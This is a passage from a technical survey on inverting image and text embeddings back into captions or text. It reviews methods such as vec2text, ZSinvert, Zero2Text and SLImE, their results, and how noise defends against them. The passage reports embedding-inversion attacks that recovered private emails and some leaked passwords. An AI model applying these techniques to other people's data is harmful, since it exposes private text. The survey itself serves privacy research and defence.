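The faults so far concern pairs of captions, but a search compares hundreds or thousands, which makes any fault in the score more serious. Each score combines how well the caption fits with some error, so the highest-scoring caption is likely to be one whose error happened to be large and positive. If 500 captions fitted a picture equally well and their errors were random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the winner would score about 0.03 above the average. A mediocre caption can therefore beat the true description, and a stronger search makes this more likely.

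Li and colleagues took optimisation further in their experiments for *L-CLIPScore*. They started with a captioning model trained on human captions and continued its training with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. One run used CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, as the reward. Another used L-CLIPScore, the similarity computed by a compressed version of CLIP. A third used a mix of CIDEr and a version of L-CLIPScore that also compares the caption with human ones.

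| Reward | L-CLIPScore | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 76.3 | 114.5 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| L-CLIPScore | 82.3 | 47.2 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Mixture | 77.7 | 118.7 | 35.4 | 20.6 |

Training on similarity alone raised the similarity, but the captions became ungrammatical and repeated the names of visible things. SPICE fell only slightly, which suggests that the captions still named mostly the right objects. The average cosine similarity rose only from about 0.305 to 0.329, since L-CLIPScore in this table is 250 times the cosine similarity.

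Repetition raises the score because of the bag-of-words behaviour. If an encoder mostly registers which things a text mentions, articles and prepositions add little to the score, and another mention of the main object may add more. Gomes and colleagues trained their scorer to give low scores to captions they had corrupted by repeating and shuffling words.

### Why fluent text can still be false

MILS largely avoids broken language because Llama's parameters stay fixed during the search, so it keeps writing ordinary English. Training could push the captioning model of Li and colleagues towards any string of words that was rewarded. Llama could still start to imitate keyword lists if several reached the top of its prompt, but there is little opportunity for this in ten rounds. Visually Guided Decoding also limits broken language by including the probability of the text in its objective.

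The language model protects only the form of the text. It can filter out "dog dog beach running dog" because nobody writes that, but it can't tell whether "a dog on a beach with a ball" is wrong about the ball. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, CIDEr could correct the content as well as the grammar because it compared each caption with human captions of the same picture. Inversion has no human captions to use.

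The false ball should usually lower the similarity score. On FOIL, a test in which one noun in a true caption is replaced by a wrong one, Li and colleagues found that CLIP scored the true caption higher in 88.7% of cases. But a search tries many captions. If it tried ten false objects, each with an independent 11.3% chance of beating the true caption, at least one would succeed 70% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because errors on the same picture tend to be correlated, but it would still be far above 11.3%.

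The false details that survive the search are also likely to be plausible. The language model proposes the ball because balls are typical of beach scenes, and the score may reward it for the same reason, since the word "ball" probably moves a caption's embedding towards such scenes. This could also explain the invented bike in the replication of MILS. Both models learned what usually occurs together, so they make the same mistake, and the embedding model is a poor check on the language model.

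### Adversarially robust encoders

A different approach is to make the encoder itself less erratic. An ordinary CLIP text encoder can react strongly to a single changed letter. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, reduced this with a training method called LEAF. For each training text, it works as follows:

1. The program puts a space at 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position where this moves the embedding furthest.
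2. It tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest.
3. Training adjusts the encoder so that the altered text gets nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives to the unaltered text.

The program skips changes that would create a new English word, since those could change the meaning. LEAF raised CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy at classifying news texts from 44.7% to 60.1% when an attacker had changed one character. It changes only the text encoder. Earlier work made image encoders robust to small pixel changes in much the same way.

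Robust image models also have gradients that are easier to interpret, and following them produces more recognisable pictures. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for text. They tried to recover 100 MSCOCO captions from their embeddings, starting from random tokens and using the gradient method behind PEZ. The robust rows use encoders trained with LEAF.

| Text encoder | Cosine similarity | Words recovered | BLEU |
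|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, standard | 0.89 | 34.4% | 8.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, robust | 0.95 | 46.4% | 12.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, standard | 0.86 | 33.5% | 8.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, robust | 0.93 | 49.0% | 13.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, standard | 0.94 | 43.7% | 5.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, robust | 0.96 | 54.8% | 12.2 |

The robust encoders did better on every measure, but even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, almost half of the words were missing. BLEU, which takes word order into account, stayed low throughout. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest bag-of-words behaviour as the reason. The search method may also contribute, because PEZ does nothing to keep its text grammatical.

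These results don't transfer directly to MILS, which uses no gradients and starts from image embeddings. A robust encoder might still help MILS by reducing the random variation between similar wordings, but LEAF trains on changed letters, whereas MILS's captions differ in whole words.

One can at least try LEAF's robust text encoder without recomputing any image embeddings. LEAF keeps the text embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, so the new encoder still works with the original image encoder. For ViT-L/14, this combination classified ImageNet photos with 73.4% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the original pair. For the larger ViT-H/14, accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 77.0%.

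## A test with known answers: recovering text from text embeddings

Abad Rocamora and colleagues could count the missing words in their experiment because each target was the embedding of a known caption. A photo has no original sentence to compare with. Text embeddings are the best check on language-model search because the search can work much as it does for images, and we can still compare its result with the original text word for word.

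The usual measure of word overlap is F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of the recovered words that occur in the original, with recall $R$, the share of the original's words that the recovered text contains:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the original is "a brown dog runs on wet sand" and the search returns "a dog runs on the beach", four words match. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/7, and F1 is 0.62, or 62 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Unlike BLEU, F1 ignores word order, so "the beach runs on a dog" would also score 62. The strictest measure is exact match, the share of texts that a method recovers without error.

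### Vec2text

Morris and colleagues first showed in 2023 that text can be recovered almost perfectly from its embedding. Their method, vec2text, uses two models. An inverter turns the target embedding into a first guess at the text. A corrector then takes the target embedding, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The program embeds the new guess and repeats the correction. For GTR, an encoder made for text search, the researchers trained both models on 5 million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens.

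| Stage, for 32-token texts | Cosine similarity | F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.91 | 67 | 31.9 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 0.96 | 80 | 50.7 | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 0.99 | 97 | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections, with beam search over guesses | 0.99 | 99 | 97.3 | 92.0% |

The last two rows have the same similarity to two decimal places, yet one has more than twice as many perfect results. A guess with a similarity of 0.99 can still get facts wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence has the painter Nabo Gass born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The second guess had 18 August 1954 in "Egeland", and the third corrected both errors.

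As in OPRO, feedback mattered most. After 50 rounds without beam search, the corrector had recovered 52.0% of the texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for a version that didn't receive the embedding of its own guess. Vec2text's starting point hardly mattered. It recovered 50.0% when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. MILS depends much more on its starting captions, probably because each query gives it much less information.

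*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) reproduced the main result with 94% exact matches. It also tested a version of vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on leaked passwords. This recovered 36% of the easy ones, like "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones. A language prior helps little in guessing a particular password, so most of the information used to recover them must have come from the embedding.

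### ZSinvert

Vec2text needs new training for every encoder, and its corrector has learned which changes to an embedding correspond to which changes in the text. MILS has no such component. A closer match is ZSinvert, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, built around an untrained search. It has three stages:

1. **First search.** A language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story" and proposes its 30 most probable next tokens for each partial text. The target's encoder embeds every extended text, and the program keeps the 30 with the highest cosine similarity to the target. This continues until the text reaches its full length.
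2. **Paraphrase refinement.** The same search runs again, but the prompt is now "write a sentence similar to:" followed by the best text so far. The language model therefore proposes variations on that text, and similarity still decides which ones survive.
3. **Correction.** A second language model reads the refined texts and predicts the original. Its answer goes into the prompt for the next round of refinement.

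In the first two stages, the program uses the language model's probabilities only to choose which tokens to try. Unlike in Visually Guided Decoding, the probabilities don't count towards the score.

The correction model never receives the target embedding. Zhang and colleagues trained it offline in ten minutes on 400 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web texts. It learned to reconstruct each passage from five search results. These results all came from one encoder, Contriever, but the trained model also worked with the other encoders. On MS MARCO, the second and third stages ran nine times for each text, which took about 90 seconds.

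### A higher score with fewer of the right words

The results for 32-token passages show what correction changed. Similarity is the cosine multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Similarity after search | Similarity after correction | F1 after search | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 93.67 | 87.38 | 31.81 | 54.39 |
| GTE | 97.15 | 94.36 | 38.10 | 52.93 |
| GTE-Qwen | 90.25 | 80.80 | 22.95 | 50.41 |
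| Contriever | 89.73 | 81.41 | 58.97 | 59.54 |

For GTR, correction raised word overlap by more than 22 points but lowered similarity by 6. A search that ranked the two texts by similarity would have kept the uncorrected one, which had fewer of the right words.

The original text has the maximum similarity of 100, but the search stopped well short, at 93.67. That means an angle of about 20 degrees between the embeddings of the original and the text it found. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a text can be 20 degrees away from the target in a great many directions. It may express the same idea in other words, or contain a few right words among odd fragments that happen to move the embedding closer. The search uses only the angle, which is the same in both cases. The corrected text is about 29 degrees away, but it reads like a normal passage and shares more words with the original.

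Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to the correction model's lack of access to the target. This also makes the higher F1 harder to interpret. The correction model was trained on MS MARCO, the collection used in the test, so it has learned how such passages are usually worded. Some of the gain may come from common words such as "the" and "of", which a search for similarity tends to leave out. F1 also doesn't count synonyms as matches, so a text's F1 can fall without the text becoming less accurate.

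The uncorrected search can recover quite specific content. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, one original read "I'm printing as we speak. I'm so excited about that picture making money!" under a subject line about St. Lucie County. The search returned "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!" The place, the printing and the money are right, but the original contains no congratulations. For GTE-Qwen, F1 on the emails was only 21.6, although GPT-4 judged that 92% of the reconstructions leaked some information. Leaking some information is an easy standard to meet, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 would reach the same judgment if the reconstruction came from a different email.

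The table also shows why we can't compare similarities between encoders. GTE's search results had a similarity of 97.15 and an F1 of 38.10, while Contriever's had a lower similarity and a much higher F1.

Morris and colleagues had found a strong correlation between similarity and BLEU, and very few texts scored high on similarity but low on BLEU. Both findings can be true. Vec2text learned to write texts like the originals, so it rarely produces a strange text that happens to have high similarity. ZSinvert's search selects directly for similarity, so it is much more likely to find one. The same over-optimisation affects image captions.

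An independent test gave a similar result. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added a little random noise to GTE embeddings and ran ZSinvert on them. The texts it produced had a similarity of 0.96 and an F1 of 12. On clean embeddings from the same encoder, vec2text's texts had a lower similarity (0.92) but a much higher F1 (76). The size of the F1 gap is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of about 50 for ZSinvert at the same noise level. The two groups used different test texts, but that seems too small a change to explain such a large difference.

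### Zero2Text

ZSinvert sends every candidate to the target's encoder, which is expensive if the encoder is a paid online service. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduce the number of queries by estimating most of the embeddings. For each new token, their method works as follows:

1. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters proposes up to 1,000 next tokens. The program skips tokens that are too similar to ones it has already chosen.
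2. A freely available encoder on the searcher's own computer embeds the extended texts. A matrix $W$ converts these local embeddings into estimates of what the target's encoder would produce.
3. The program sends only a small selection of the candidates to the target's encoder and uses the returned embeddings to improve $W$.
4. It scores all the candidates and keeps the ten best texts.

The matrix comes from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Let the rows of $E$ be the local embeddings of all texts sent so far, and the rows of $\tilde E$ the embeddings that came back. Then

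$$W=(E^{\top}E+\lambda I)^{-1}E^{\top}\tilde E$$

The penalty $\lambda$, set to 0.1, is essential at the start. The first step sends only 150 texts, but each local embedding has 768 numbers, so infinitely many matrices would convert those 150 embeddings perfectly. The penalty selects a single matrix that fits well and has small entries. The paper calls the method "training-free", meaning that it needs no training in advance, though it still fits a new $W$ for every target.

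The score combines the language model's preference with the similarity:

$$S=Z(y)+c\,Z(\cos)$$

Here $y$ is the language model's raw score for the token. $Z$ subtracts the average over all candidates and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the two quantities on the same scale. The weight $c$ is the average cosine similarity between the estimated and actual embeddings of the texts sent in that step, so similarity gets more weight when the estimates are accurate.

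Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 12, 10 and 8 and similarities of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.56. After rescaling, the first token has 1.22 for language and −1.22 for similarity, and the second has 0 and 1.22. The first has the highest combined score if $c$ is below 0.5, and the second does if $c$ is above 0.5. If the similarities were 0.550, 0.562 and 0.556 instead, the rescaled values would be the same. The formula can therefore give a lot of weight to differences that are mostly noise.

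Kim and colleagues tested the method on 200 MS MARCO texts for each of four encoders. BLEU-2 measures matching words and word pairs.

| Target's encoder | Cosine similarity | BLEU-2 | F1-like overlap (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 0.75 | 10.95 | 26.44 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.73 | 13.45 | 32.22 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.70 | 17.14 | 37.85 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.66 | 16.42 | 37.52 |

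These scores are modest. The paper reports that Zero2Text's BLEU-2 on text-embedding-3-large is 6.4 times that of vec2text, but vec2text scored 2.55 because Kim and colleagues had trained it on 1,000 pairs from a different collection, whereas Morris and colleagues used 5 million. The comparison shows that Zero2Text is much better with almost no training data, which is the case it was designed for, but not that it recovers text better than a properly trained vec2text.

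Replacing the local encoder with a multilingual model, mE5-Large-Instruct, raised the overlap for GTR from 26.44 to 35.44. A better local encoder probably gives better estimates, so the program discards fewer good candidates without checking them.

One of the paper's examples also contains a typical confabulation. The original text describes BACnet as a communication protocol used mainly in building automation, heating and ventilation. The recovered text correctly names BACnet and identifies it as a protocol used in building automation, but adds that it is the most widely used communication protocol in the building industry, a claim that isn't in the original.

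All these methods need some access to the target's encoder, or at least examples of its output. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, show that someone querying a search engine can sometimes identify its encoder by comparing the documents it returns with those that known encoders would return.

### Commercial embedding models

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* reports newer results for vec2text on two commercial encoders and GTR. Each encoder had its own inverter and corrector, trained on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and tested on 800 texts of each of five kinds. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

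| Kind of text | GTR | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

All the texts had 60 to 80 characters, so the study can't show how length affects recovery. The results for GTR are far below the 92% reported in 2023, even though the texts are shorter. The main reason is probably the smaller search, which allowed at most five corrections and used no beam search. The figures are therefore closer to a lower bound on what the embeddings contain than to a measure of it.

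The differences between kinds of text suggest that the language prior matters. Many health questions begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a model can fill in from very little information. Paraphrasing the general instructions kept their meaning but made the wording less predictable, and recovery fell for all three encoders. The study didn't run vec2text with the wrong embedding or with none, so we can't tell how much of each score came from the prior.

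The study also used BERTScore, which compares meaning, and every kind of prose scored above 87 out of 100 for every encoder. As in the tests of Visually Guided Decoding, these scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In one example, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults became a question about its symptoms and treatment, which is on the same topic but requests different information.

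### Longer texts

Recovery gets harder with length. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on texts from collections it hadn't trained on, and Seputis and Langerak repeated some of these tests:

| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, original study | BLEU, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
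| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The replication's results were often worse, perhaps because Seputis and Langerak had to use a different trained version of the model and tested more texts per collection. But the trend is the same in both columns.

An embedding has more than enough room to store texts of these lengths. According to The Gradient, an embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 24,576 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any 32-token text needs about 500 bits, and a 128-token text needs about 2,000. But training doesn't push the encoder to store exact wording, because it rewards only similar vectors for related texts.

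A trained inverter can also do poorly on passages whose lengths differ from those it was trained on. The version of vec2text for passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, while a version made for 32 tokens had recovered 60.9%. Seputis and Langerak have no clear explanation. Length can't be the whole reason, since the same 128-token version did very well on Quora's even shorter questions. The 32-token passages may have been harder to recover because, unlike the questions, they had been cut off, often in the middle of a sentence.

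ZSinvert's F1 hardly changed with text length. With Contriever, it was 52 for 16-token texts and 53 for 128-token texts, but similarity fell from 81 to 73. Two long texts share more common words by chance than two short ones do, so a steady F1 doesn't mean that the search recovered long texts as well as short ones.

### Noisy embeddings

Owners of text databases sometimes add random noise to their embeddings to prevent inversion. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each number, search quality for GTR fell by only 2%, while vec2text's BLEU fell from 80 to 10. When Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to 8 bits, BLEU on one collection dropped from 59 to 19 and search quality stayed the same. Recovering a text's exact wording evidently depends on very small differences between embeddings.

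Wang and colleagues explain why noise affects vec2text so badly. If the encoder's owner adds noise to every embedding, the searcher gets a noisy target and also a noisy embedding of each guess. The corrector works from the difference between them:

$$(z+\epsilon_1)-(\hat z+\epsilon_2)=(z-\hat z)+(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)$$

The clean embeddings are $z$ for the target and $\hat z$ for the guess. As the guess improves, $z-\hat z$ shrinks, but the noise term doesn't. For embeddings with 768 numbers, the noise term has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the noise in a single embedding. Near the right answer, the corrector therefore responds mostly to noise.

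Their own method first passes both embeddings through a small network that removes some of the noise. They trained this network without clean embeddings, using a statistical formula that estimates the remaining error when the size of the noise is known. BLEU for GTR rose from 19 to 49, compared with 63 on clean embeddings. The noisy embeddings therefore still contained much of the information that vec2text had failed to recover.

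ZSinvert is less sensitive to noise because it uses the embedding only to rank candidates. At a noise level of 0.01, its F1 for GTR was 54, the same as without noise. At 0.1, which made the embeddings useless for search, F1 was still 32, about what the uncorrected search achieved on clean embeddings. Some of that score probably comes from the correction model's knowledge of MS MARCO passages. Running ZSinvert with the embedding of an unrelated passage would show how much.

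### What carries over to images

MILS selects captions by cosine similarity, as ZSinvert's search does, so it too can reject a more accurate text for a higher-scoring one. If specific details such as a birthplace can be wrong at a similarity of 0.99, we should expect at least as many such errors in captions, whose similarities to their images are far lower. The results on length suggest a search will recover a simple scene much better than a crowded one.

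An image, though, has no single correct text, and its embedding comes from a different encoder than the candidates' embeddings, so nobody knows the highest similarity a caption could reach. Noise creates a milder version of this problem. With noise of 0.01, even the original text has an average similarity of only 0.92 to its own GTR embedding, but a search that uses only the ranking still works. Unlike random noise, the gap between images and texts is systematic, and an image embedding contains information that no short caption expresses.

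To work on images, Vec2text's corrector would also need training on pairs of images and captions, because the difference between the image's embedding and the caption's embedding would include the modality gap.

How much text can be recovered also depends on the encoder. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, ran a known-answer test on CLIP's own text encoder. They trained a decoder to reconstruct captions from their embeddings and tested it on 18,100 prompts, many of them too odd to guess, such as "a crab lifting a rhino". The decoder recovered 28.5% of the prompts exactly from CLIP ViT-L/14 and 41.6% from Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained only on text. It recovered 92.9% from an encoder made for this task, so the decoder was not the main limit.

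| Example of the kind of prompt | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| a cat that is not orange | 10.4% | 32.8% |
| two cats | 3.0% | 37.3% |

Exact match is a harsh measure here. CLIP's decoder often turned phrases like "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which has the right number. The decoder also made only one attempt, and vec2text's first guesses were almost never exact either. Still, Kamath and colleagues found that when the decoder failed on a type of detail, CLIP was also poor at choosing between captions for an image that differed in that detail.

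Two captions with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score for every picture, which limits image inversion even if the image embedding is perfect.

One could measure this limit for MILS by giving it the SigLIP text embedding of a human caption as the target. The generator, scorer and starting phrases would stay the same, but the human caption would be a known answer with a similarity of 1. If MILS failed to recover a detail in this easier test, the absence of that detail from its caption for the photo would be only weak evidence about the image embedding.

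## What a reconstruction can show about the information in an embedding

A search can miss details that an embedding contains, even when the target is a known text. With a photo, the opposite error matters just as much, because a caption can include a correct detail that the embedding didn't supply. Suppose a search returns "Brown dog running on wet sand with a ball", and the photo does show a ball. The argument that the embedding contains information about the ball goes like this:

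1. The recovered caption mentions a ball.
2. The search would have been less likely to mention a ball if the embedding contained no information about one.
3. So the scores probably favoured captions with a ball.
4. The scores depend on the photo only through its embedding, so the embedding probably contains information about the ball.

Step 4 holds for MILS because its language model receives only captions and scores, but it fails for PromptEvolver because that language model also receives the picture. Step 2 is usually the weakest step. For example, language models often add balls to beach scenes, and the starting phrases come from ImageNet classes, which include several kinds of ball.

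We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose we think it equally likely beforehand that the embedding does or doesn't contain information about a detail. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that it does, once we have read the caption:

| Detail | Mentioned if the embedding contains it | Mentioned if it doesn't | Probability after a mention | Probability after no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
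| a ball | 45% | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| a lighthouse | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

A mention of the lighthouse is strong evidence that the embedding contains that detail, because the language model would hardly ever add a lighthouse unprompted, while a mention of the ball is only weak evidence. Leaving out either detail barely changes the probability that the embedding contains it, because the scorer, the generator or the word limit often keeps out details that are in the embedding. We could learn much from an omission only if we knew that the search nearly always finds such details when they are there.

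A single correct caption can't establish that embeddings contain information about a ball, because that claim also means that embeddings of photos with a ball differ systematically from embeddings of photos without one.

### Information that is present and information that a method can use

The standard measure of what one variable reveals about another is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

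Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, or the average uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If $X$ is the embedding and $Y$ is whether the photo shows a ball, $I(X;Y)$ measures how much an ideal observer could learn about $Y$ from $X$.

No real method is an ideal observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer can use:

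$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The function $f$ takes $x$ and assigns a probability to each possible $y$. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the average surprise of the best function in $\mathcal V$, and $\varnothing$ means the function gets no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information, or V-information, equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

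CLIP's trouble with matching colours to objects shows how large the difference can be. In one test, CLIP picked the true caption out of two 56% of the time, and 95% of the time after Koishigarina and colleagues applied their matrix to the text embeddings. The image embeddings were the same both times. If an observer learns only which caption was picked, and errors are equally common both ways, the choice provides 0.01 bits out of a possible 1 at 56% accuracy and 0.71 bits at 95%. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation has high total information about something but low usable information because the encoding is highly nonlinear. In CLIP's case, though, even a linear classifier can extract the information.

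A trained classifier might be able to find almost anything in a vector with hundreds of entries. To test this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register which attributes a scene contains but not which object has them. Classifiers trained on those image embeddings named an object's attribute correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 96% for classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings. Guessing between the two colours in a scene would be correct 50% of the time.

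For MILS, $\mathcal V$ is limited to what one can infer from similarity scores for the captions that a particular language model proposes. A good recovered caption therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the embedding, if we compare it with a good guess made without the embedding. If a better guess was possible, we overestimate the gain from the embedding.

### How many bits the search can pass on

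We can also calculate an upper limit on how much the language model learns about a picture. If it received only the best of 30,000 starting captions, it would receive one of 30,000 possible messages, which is at most

$$\log_2 30{,}000\approx 14.9\text{ bits.}$$

MILS gives it an ordered list of 50. There are 30,000 choices for the top caption, 29,999 for the next and so on, so the limit is

$$\log_2(30{,}000\times 29{,}999\times\dots\times 29{,}951)\approx 744\text{ bits.}$$

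About 214 of these bits come from the order. If the scores lie between 0 and 0.4 and the prompt gives them to four decimal places, 50 sorted scores add at most about 385 more. Ranking 50 new captions among the 50 old ones in each later round adds at most another 311 bits, since there are 100!/50! ways to do it.

These limits follow from the data processing inequality. The picture determines the embedding, the embedding determines the list, and the language model works from the list. Random choices in the language model's output add variety but no information about the picture. If the model received only the top caption and made no random choices, it could write at most 30,000 different descriptions, however many photos there were.

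The real amounts are far lower. Once we know that the top phrase describes a terrier, several of the other 49 are easy to predict, so they add little information. The final caption probably sets the tightest limit. If a ten-token caption is about as predictable as the prompts from Visually Guided Decoding, which had a perplexity of 89, it conveys at most about 65 bits on average.

None of this limits how much information the embedding contains or how many correct details a caption can include. A 768-number vector has room for 24,576 bits, and the search reads only a small part of whatever is there. A few bits may be enough to identify a kitchen, and the language model can then add a sink, cupboards and a table from general knowledge. All three may be correct without any further information from the embedding.

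A similar limit applies to what we can infer from contrastive training. Xu and colleagues note that estimates of mutual information based on a contrastive loss can't exceed $\log N$ for a batch of size $N$, which is 15 bits for CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs. So a perfect training loss would show only that pictures and captions share at least 15 bits, even if the embeddings contain more.

### Controls

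#### The same search with a different embedding

The most direct way to measure what the language prior contributes is to run the search with another vector in place of the picture's embedding. A random vector contains no information about the picture, but it may lie far from any real image embedding and produce strange captions. The average of many image embeddings represents a generic photo. An embedding of another photo is the most realistic replacement, though the result depends on which photo we choose.

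Suppose captions mention a ball in 45% of searches on photos of dogs playing with a ball on a beach. In searches on random photos, the figure is 2%. The logarithm of the ratio gives the gain for this detail in bits:

$$\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.02}\approx 4.5$$

But most of this gain may come from the dog and the beach, which make a ball more likely. If 30% of searches on photos of dogs on beaches without a ball still produce a caption that mentions one, the gain from the ball itself is only log<sub>2</sub>(0.45/0.30), or 0.6 bits. A fair control therefore uses photos that match the target in everything except the detail being tested. This comparison corresponds to conditional V-information, which measures what an input adds to what another variable already provides.

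The gain for a single case is called pointwise V-information, and it can be negative. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, a negative value means the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. If only 15% of the captions for photos with a ball mentioned the ball, the gain over the matched photos would be −1 bit.

Such a test would require about 160 photos of each kind to distinguish 45% from 30% reliably. That would cost less than $20 at the six cents per image that Benhammou and colleagues measured for MILS.

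#### Scoring the true description

When a recovered caption is wrong, we can score a correct one against the same embedding. If the correct caption scores higher than the recovered one, the search failed, because the generator didn't propose it. If it scores lower, the scorer failed, and a longer search would not have helped.

The recovered caption's score probably includes some luck, because the caption was selected from hundreds of candidates, while the human caption was a single attempt. A fairer comparison is between the average scores of many versions of each caption, all written to the same length limit. To test one detail, we can change only one word in each sentence, such as "ball" to "shoe".

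An embedding may contain a detail even when the scorer fails on it, as CLIP's trouble with colours illustrates. Training a simple classifier on the embeddings can show whether the detail is there.

#### Rescoring with another encoder

Scoring a caption with a different encoder can show whether it scored highest because of quirks in the original one. If adding "with a ball" raises the score under SigLIP but not under an unrelated model, the increase probably came from a quirk of SigLIP. This check requires the photo, because the other encoder has to compute its own embedding of it.

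Agreement between the encoders is harder to interpret. Two encoders trained on similar web data may both associate beaches with balls, so they could agree on a ball that isn't in the photo. Even if the second encoder is right about the ball, it is using its own embedding of the photo, so its agreement is evidence that the caption is true, not that SigLIP's embedding contains the ball.

#### Pictures that differ in one detail

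One can also edit a photo to remove only the ball, run the search on both versions, and compare the captions. If the captions mention the ball much more often for the version that shows it, the embedding must contain information about the ball, because the language model, the starting phrases and the rest of the scene are the same.

Koishigarina and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP, using classifiers instead of generated text. Every picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained one red sphere. Because red things and spheres appear in every picture, a list of colours and shapes can't reveal the extra object. Linear classifiers on the image embeddings detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while comparing the pictures with captions did no better than chance. A caption search on these pictures would probably miss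 the red sphere, even though the embedding contains information about it.

#### Other generators

If a detail disappears when another language model writes the captions, it probably came from the first model's prior, or the second model never proposed it. Running the second model's search with the detail added to a few starting captions can distinguish these explanations. If the detail appears in several models' captions, the embedding may support it, or the models may share a bias learned from similar texts. Ashutosh and colleagues tried several language models in MILS, but they compared average performance rather than individual details.

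### SLImE

A much larger test of reading image embeddings came from research on privacy. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, asked what someone could learn from leaked embeddings without access to the encoder that produced them. Their method, SLImE, retrieves short tags and then has language models turn them into sentences:

1. A parser breaks MSCOCO's captions into tags such as "wooden table" and "metal shelf".
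2. A retrieval model learns which tags belong to which image embeddings from a publicly available encoder.
3. A matrix converts leaked embeddings into that encoder's space. Least squares fits the matrix to up to 10,000 pictures whose embeddings are known in both spaces.
4. The retrieval model finds the 10 best tags for each converted embedding, and DeepSeek-V3.2 writes captions from them.

Chen and colleagues tested embeddings from CLIP, Nomic and the commercial services of Google (Gemini) and Cohere. The table gives results on nocaps, an image collection that includes objects absent from MSCOCO. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a generated caption shares, in order, with the best-matching human caption.

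| Encoder | ROUGE-L, pictures similar to MSCOCO's | ROUGE-L, less similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| Cohere | 38.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini | 38.2 | 35.0 |
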